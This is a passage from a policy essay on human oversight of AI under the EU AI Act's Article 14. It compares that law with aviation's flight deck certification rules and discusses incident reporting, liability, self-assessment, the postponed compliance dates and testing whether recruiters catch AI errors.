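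The inspector would then have to decide who was at fault. If the instructions for use allowed 30 files an hour and the employer demanded 60, the employer probably breached its duty to follow the instructions. If recruiters kept to 30 and still missed most errors, the design is the more likely cause. Many private employers will have few written records of how they organised oversight. The Act's requirement to describe this in a fundamental rights impact assessment applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

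Authorities may also lack human factors specialists. The Act lists the expertise authorities need, including AI technology, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, but it does not mention human factors.

A provider or deployer that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. The authority must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, which should help a provider that ran a serious trial and still breached its duties.

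### Incidents and near misses

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement affecting people in several countries. Providers that the AI Office supervises report to that office. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws.

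The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a misclassification as an example of an incident or malfunction, but providers have to report one only if it leads to one of the serious harms the Act lists. For fundamental rights, the draft would limit reporting to breaches that interfere with them significantly and on a large scale. Recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity would qualify, but a single misread diploma almost certainly would not. If a recruiter noticed the pattern of exclusion and stopped the rejections in time, the provider would probably have nothing to report.

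The draft would also exclude incidents that result from "unexpected errors by the system-users". A recruiter's acceptance of a discriminatory ranking should usually not count as unexpected, because Article 14 names over-reliance as a tendency to plan for. The draft's examples of reportable harm also include a doctor who makes a wrong treatment decision because of an incorrect AI analysis. But the provider decides first whether an error was unexpected, and it might argue that the recruiter's was, since it has an interest in that conclusion. EU law on medical devices is clearer, because its definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features". The European Commission quotes that definition in a footnote to the draft but does not adopt it.

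After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authorities can check its work, but the Act creates no equivalent of the NTSB to explain why the recruiter missed the error. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), could provide a clue. It has separate fields for the dates of the incident and its detection, and the gap between them would show how long the problem went unnoticed.

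Information about near misses is shared less widely. An employer has to monitor the software and, where relevant, inform the provider. The provider must collect and analyse data to evaluate whether its product still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14, so it has good reason to ask employers how often recruiters catch errors. But it does not have to share the answers with competitors, even if their software misreads the same diplomas.

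The recruiter has little reason to volunteer information either. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act, but it does not guarantee leniency for a recruiter who admits approving 60 rejections without reading them. A recruiter who admits this to their employer may lose their job, whereas a pilot can report a similar lapse to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone.

Article 73 also does not require anyone to publish incident reports. The AI Office must publish its decisions on infringements, but it can publish a decision about a fine without explaining how a screen misled a recruiter. Researchers can publish what they find, but they will rarely have access to an employer's logs. The groups that studied flight deck automation in 1996 and 2013 could read accident reports from many countries and pilots' accounts of their mistakes. A similar group studying AI oversight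 would depend mostly on experiments, news reports and whatever companies chose to release.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A recruiter who approves a rejection could easily end up in this position, since they did not choose the software, the screen layout or the number of files.

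Accident investigators often avoid treating pilots this way. The Strasbourg investigators criticised the crew's monitoring but also asked for a better display. After the Nagoya crash, in which the crew fought the autopilot, the FAA set up the group whose report led to the flight deck rule.

Courts, which have to decide who is guilty or who must pay, have a more mixed record. In 2003 a Japanese court ordered China Airlines to pay damages for the Nagoya crash, in which the pilots died, and cleared Airbus of liability. In 2006 a French court acquitted all six people tried over the Strasbourg crash, in which the pilots also died. The six included a former Airbus executive, airline and aviation authority officials, and an air traffic controller.

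Pilots who survive are more exposed to punishment. In 2005 a Tuninter ATR 72 ran out of fuel and came down in the sea off Sicily, killing 16 people. Mechanics had fitted a fuel gauge designed for a smaller model, so it showed more fuel than the plane had. At the first trial, in 2009, an Italian court sentenced the captain to ten years in prison, although the emergency began with the mechanics' mistake. The court also convicted managers and maintenance staff.

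The case closest to AI oversight is a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for failing to adequately assess risks, supervise its drivers and counter their tendency to become complacent. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

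Elish's idea fits this case only partly. The driver could have watched the road and braked, which is more control than the idea implies. But Uber had left one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, the kind of job Bainbridge had warned about. The investigators took that into account, while the criminal case ended with only the driver's conviction.

The AI Act's fines apply to companies and public bodies, so a recruiter would not be fined for missing an error. They could still become a moral crumple zone, because the provider investigates the incident and the employer can discipline the recruiter. To decide whether the design contributed, someone would have to check whether other recruiters miss the same error on the same screen. Neither the provider nor the employer has much incentive to do this when the result could make it liable.

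### Should providers assess themselves?

Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and there may be no practical alternative for most products. Authorities can spend years on an airliner because new designs are rare. There are far more AI products, many of them from small companies, and a provider may update one every month. If every update needed outside approval, one that corrected how a hiring tool reads foreign diplomas might wait in a queue while recruiters kept using the faulty version. Notified bodies would also have to find people who understand both AI and human factors. Outside approval also does not guarantee a good result, since regulators approved both the A320's dial and the 737 MAX.

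The main argument against self-assessment is that checks after sale depend on somebody noticing the harm, and rejected applicants often cannot. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain significant decisions about them, but they have to ask for it, and they could learn that they received a low score without finding out that it was wrong.

Self-assessment can also discourage testing. A provider that finds its product does not comply must correct it immediately. If a trial shows that recruiters miss most errors, the provider may have to redesign the screen and delay the launch. A competitor that never runs a trial can sign the same declaration with less trouble. It risks an inspector later asking for its test reports, but it may reasonably expect no inspection.

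The FAA keeps much more control under aviation's system of delegation, although critics sometimes call that self-certification too. It authorises the company's unit, can inspect the records and take back individual findings, and issues the type certificate itself. Its 2013 plan for the flight deck rule, under which company employees recommended findings and FAA officials reviewed them, could be a model for AI oversight.

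The AI Act allows something similar. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies, "or parts thereof", to recruitment and the other listed uses. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It could have them review only the plan and results of the oversight trial, and leave the rest of the assessment to the provider. This would cost far less than a full outside assessment. It would also give providers a reason to run the trial, because they would have to show the results to a notified body.

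## Should AI oversight rules wait for aviation's kind of evidence?

AI oversight rules probably should not wait. Experiments already show that overseers miss many errors, and evidence about mistakes in everyday use is unlikely to appear unless somebody is required to collect it. The case for delaying detailed standards is stronger, because a bad standard can protect the companies that follow it.

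### Two timelines

The US flight deck rule came almost 17 years after the report that called for it. The first duties under Article 14 will apply less than seven years after the draft law.

| Step | US flight deck rule | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | June 1996, a report recommending a rule | April 2021, a proposed law |
| Agreed text | June 2004, from the working group | June 2024, from the EU's legislators |
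| Official guidance on compliance | 2013, the same year as the rule | Unfinished in late 2026 |
| First duties | 2013, for new applications | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |

The totals exaggerate the difference, because the American count starts with a recommendation and the European one with a complete draft. The FAA took two years and three months from formal proposal to adoption, and the EU took three years and two months. Aviation's extra years came before the FAA's formal proposal in February 2011. The working group spent almost five years deciding what manufacturers could reasonably show, which the EU largely left until after adoption. More than six and a half years then passed between the group's final report and the FAA's proposal.

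### Why the EU postponed the duties

Recruitment software and other listed uses were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, gave them 16 more months and gave AI in regulated products 12 more. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies that this is not a general pause. For example, the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system still began in August 2026.

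In recital 40 of the regulation, the European Union says it postponed the duties because standards, other guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. It says keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. Danish Standards also says the postponement was partly meant to allow standards to be ready before the duties begin.

The standards are optional, and Article 14 would have been binding without them. But each provider would then have had to decide for itself what "effectively" means, and an inspector might have disagreed later.

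The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are late again. The regulation also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring products after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin. It sets no deadline for the guidelines on Article 14.

### What aviation actually waited for

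Broadly, aviation gathered evidence before writing its rule, while the EU wrote its rule first and is still working out how companies can show compliance. But aviation did not wait for every kind of evidence.

By 1996 the FAA's team knew that crews misunderstood their automation and that confusing designs had passed certification. By 2004 the working group had wording that manufacturers could use. When the FAA adopted the rule in 2013, it still had no sound way to predict error rates and no proof that the European version had made crews safer.

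The evidence of a problem with AI oversight is in one respect better than the evidence aviation had in 1996. The FAA's team ran no experiments, whereas researchers have since tested recruiters, doctors and programmers under controlled conditions, often with planted errors. But there is no large collection of reports on AI oversight from real workplaces.

### The case for waiting

A new technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. This problem for regulators is named after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

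Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses this dilemma in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to explain why the company at first favoured disclosure rules. Amodei argues that a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless compliance work and missed the most serious risks, while disclosure would produce evidence for a better law later. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for mandatory testing modelled on the FAA's. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate it, and Amodei is writing about dangers such as biological weapons, not recruitment.

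Article 14 could still create pointless work. Without a standard, a provider might write a 40-page oversight policy, add a banner about automation bias and never find out whether recruiters catch the system's errors.

Article 14 is largely outcome-based regulation, which sets a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. This suits products that change quickly, but someone must be able to check the result. In the 1990s, New Zealand replaced many detailed building rules with performance goals, such as keeping water out. Thousands of homes later leaked and rotted. The political scientist Peter May concluded that the system had given builders flexibility without enough accountability. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving advanced AI models much as the FAA approves aircraft. It similarly argues that the FAA's lists of requirements work only because each item corresponds to experimental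 results. "Effective oversight" doesn't yet correspond to any agreed experiment.

A hasty standard could also entrench bad practice. A standard written in 2021 might reasonably have required providers to show an explanation beside every score, but explanations have not proved a reliable remedy for automation bias. A provider that followed the standard would still have been presumed to comply with the law, and would have had little reason to try a better screen.

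This is a good argument against prescribing screen designs too early but a weaker one against requiring tests, because a test can show that the prescribed design does not work.

### The case against waiting

The harm continues while regulators wait. Suppose that recruiters use AI scores for a million applications a year and that 2% of the scores are wrong. If the rule would have raised the share of errors that recruiters catch from 50% to 80%, a 16-month delay lets through this many additional errors:

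*1,000,000 × 16/12 × 0.02 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 8,000*

These figures are invented. If the rule produced only banners and paperwork, the detection rate would stay at 50% and delaying the rule would not harm applicants. Much of the disagreement about waiting therefore concerns whether an early rule would change what companies do.

The delay will also have effects after it ends, because products already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until they are significantly redesigned. Under recital 39 of the European Union's regulation, selling a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. The delay gives providers another 16 months to qualify products for this exemption. The exemption could also discourage a provider from redesigning a confusing screen, if the redesign would end it.

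Waiting for accidents makes less sense for recruitment than it did for aviation, because rejected applicants rarely learn of the software's mistakes. Regulators might have no more evidence after ten years than they have now, even if the software repeated the same mistake thousands of times.

Studies also take longer than product updates. The Joint Research Centre ran its experiment with recruiters and bankers in the summer of 2023 and published the full report in 2025, by which time a provider could have replaced its software several times. Findings about people stay valid longer, and much of what Bainbridge wrote about monitoring in 1983 still holds. A standard could base its general requirements on such findings and have each provider test its current product.

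A rule can also produce the evidence that its critics want to wait for. Europe's interim policy of 2001 made Airbus carry out demonstrations that it probably would not have done otherwise. While the AI Act was still a proposal, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, argued for requiring tests of human oversight. Article 9 arguably requires them now, but providers can keep the results in their own files, where nobody else can learn from them.

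American proposals have a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI framework that details how federal law would override state laws but is much vaguer about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessments. If Congress adopted such a plan, companies could face the same problem that led the EU to postpone its requirements.

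It seems better to impose a binding duty to test now than to wait, provided that authorities can see the results and the standard leaves room for better designs. A duty to test, unlike a duty to use a particular design, is useful even when nobody knows which design is best.

### Courses between the two

Regulators can act on partial evidence without fixing every detail. Aviation had used most of the following methods before 2013.

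| Method | Did aviation use it before 2013? | What it could mean for recruitment software |
|---|---|---|
| Interim guidance | Yes, through the 2001 policy | Guidelines stating that a warning about automation bias is not enough |
| Evidence scaled to novelty | Yes, since the 2001 policy covered only novel features | A trial for a new kind of score, a description for a familiar one |
| Approval limited to tested uses | Yes, through aircraft categories and operating limits | A maximum number of files an hour, and only tested CV formats |
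| Shared incident data | Yes, through NASA's reporting scheme and pooled industry data | Anonymous reports of errors that recruiters missed or nearly missed |
| Scheduled revision | Not for the flight deck rule | A test method that expires after three years unless renewed |

Interim guidance is the quickest of these options. The Commission could publish a provisional test plan for overseers in 2027 and correct it after providers had tried it. But providers could ignore optional guidance. The 2001 policy had more effect because authorities applied it through special conditions on individual aircraft projects. The AI Act has no similar procedure for recruitment software.

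The amount of evidence a provider must supply should depend on potential harm as well as novelty. DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, ties the evidence to the harm a failure could cause. Its levels run from A, for catastrophic failures, to E, for failures with no effect on safety, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). A credit-scoring tool can do serious damage even if banks have used similar tools for years, so familiarity alone should not exempt its provider from a trial.

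Limiting approval to tested uses would suit AI well, since the same model can rank nurses, drivers or accountants. *Certified Safe* suggests categories based on where a model will operate, similar to those for aircraft. A provider that had tested its recruitment software only on German and French CVs could sell it for those and add Polish ones after another trial. For most high-risk AI, no authority issues an approval, so the provider would have to state the limit in the instructions for use, and the employer would have to respect it.

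Aviation also shared information long before the flight deck rule. According to *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, industry, labour and government bodies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to find hazards before they caused accidents. The team was one of the two bodies behind the 2013 study of flight deck automation. For AI, *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting from liability and create independent investigators. Researchers quoted in MIT IMES's *Stratospheric safety standards* want people who report unsafe health AI to get limited immunity, as pilots do.

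The 2026 amendments made such information harder to compare. They removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' monitoring plans and provided for a voluntary one instead. The European Union said this would give providers flexibility. But if one company counts overridden scores and another counts complaints, nobody can combine their figures.

The same amendments expanded another source of evidence, testing in real workplaces before sale. Providers of listed systems could already do this, and makers of AI in regulated products now can too, subject to safeguards. A provider can also join a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which it develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. There, the two agree on a plan for workplace tests, much as a manufacturer and the FAA agree on a means of compliance. The plan would need to cover the errors that matter, as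 the A320's trial flights showed.

Scheduled revision is the one method here that doesn't come from aviation. Seventeen years passed between the FAA's 1996 study and its successor, and the American rule has not changed since 2013. AI changes too quickly for gaps that long. An expiry date on a test method would force the standards bodies to review it, but a late revision could leave companies without a standard.

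### Going without the AI, or without relying on the check

Sometimes the right response to a failed trial is to stop using the software. This fits Green's view that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly questions the practice of making human review the default safeguard in government.

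Suppose that an employer and a provider agree that no more than 1% of final scores may be wrong. The software gets 3% wrong, and a trial shows that recruiters catch 40% of those errors. Ignoring correct scores that recruiters spoil, the share still wrong is:

*0.03 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.018*

At 1.8%, the combination fails. The provider could improve the screen or reduce the software's own error rate to about 1.7%, at which point the recruiters would catch enough of the remaining errors. If it can do neither, it should not sell the software for rejecting people, though the software might still be useful for scheduling interviews.

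A provider might instead make the software accurate enough that nobody has to catch its errors. Boeing partly did this when it redesigned MCAS so that safety depended less on the crew's response. Article 14 would still require an override, but the provider would not have to rely on recruiters using it. This is more honest than assigning someone a check that a trial has shown to be useless.

But removing AI is not necessarily safer. A recruiter reading 150 applications unaided will also misread some diplomas, and professionals working without AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment favoured one gender. The trial therefore needs a group working without the software. If that group does worse, withdrawing the software would harm applicants. If nobody can show that the software helps, Green's position is more convincing, particularly where the people affected can't refuse its use or see its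 mistakes.

### Is aviation the wrong model?

In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) argues that aviation's success does not carry over to other fields, though he writes about nuclear reactors rather than AI. A critical aircraft system must average more than a billion hours between failures, and testing one system for that long would take over 114,000 years. Regulators therefore combine shorter tests with calculations about backup systems, but both depend on assumptions that may be wrong. Even when the test is firing birds into a running engine, experts disagree about which birds to use, how many and at what speed.

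Downer instead thinks airliners are reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from the enormous number of hours that nearly identical aircraft have flown. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to provide that experience. AI products have plenty of users, but unlike airliners, they change often, and employers use them in different ways.

This is a strong objection to expecting AI regulation to match aviation's safety record. It is a weaker objection to testing overseers, which takes dozens or hundreds of seeded errors, not a billion hours. Downer's doubts about whether tests resemble reality still apply, as Boeing's simulator trials showed. But in a review of work by the safety researcher Carl Macrae, Downer also thinks that other fields could learn from how aviation uses near misses.

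Downer's argument also counts against a more optimistic use of the analogy. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI law, which has no verifiable limits on risk, with aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours for critical functions such as flight control. It adds that a failure of software certified under aviation's standard has never caused a commercial aircraft to crash. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this, because MCAS did what its designers had specified. But software can meet its specification and still depend on a bad assumption about people, and the FAA has never set a numerical limit for crew errors.

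Others accept part of the analogy. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that AI, unlike aviation software, may develop unforeseen abilities or be used in unexpected ways. It still recommends adopting aviation's documentation and independent checks. Vermeer, cited in *Beyond Training*, finds that nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each offer partial lessons for governing AI, but not a complete template.

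David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, opposes any AI regulator. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks compares such an agency to the DMV, the American offices that license drivers, and expects models to wait in long queues for approval while China moves ahead. Kahn replies that industries such as restaurants and cars remain competitive under safety rules, and that China already has some AI laws stricter than those in the United States. The two are arguing about the most advanced models, but queues would also be a problem for recruitment software if every update needed approval. A duty to run a trial and give the results to an authority would not create queues, because the provider could start selling without waiting for an answer.

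*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* suggests a narrower use of aviation's experience. It argues that aviation's requirements can transfer to the documents that govern AI systems, but not to the systems themselves. One requirement is that a claim holds only in a stated context. For example, a provider could declare that recruiters using version 4 of its software catch 90% of misread diplomas when they review no more than 30 files an hour. An employer that asked recruiters to review 60, or installed version 5, would know that the claim no longer applied.
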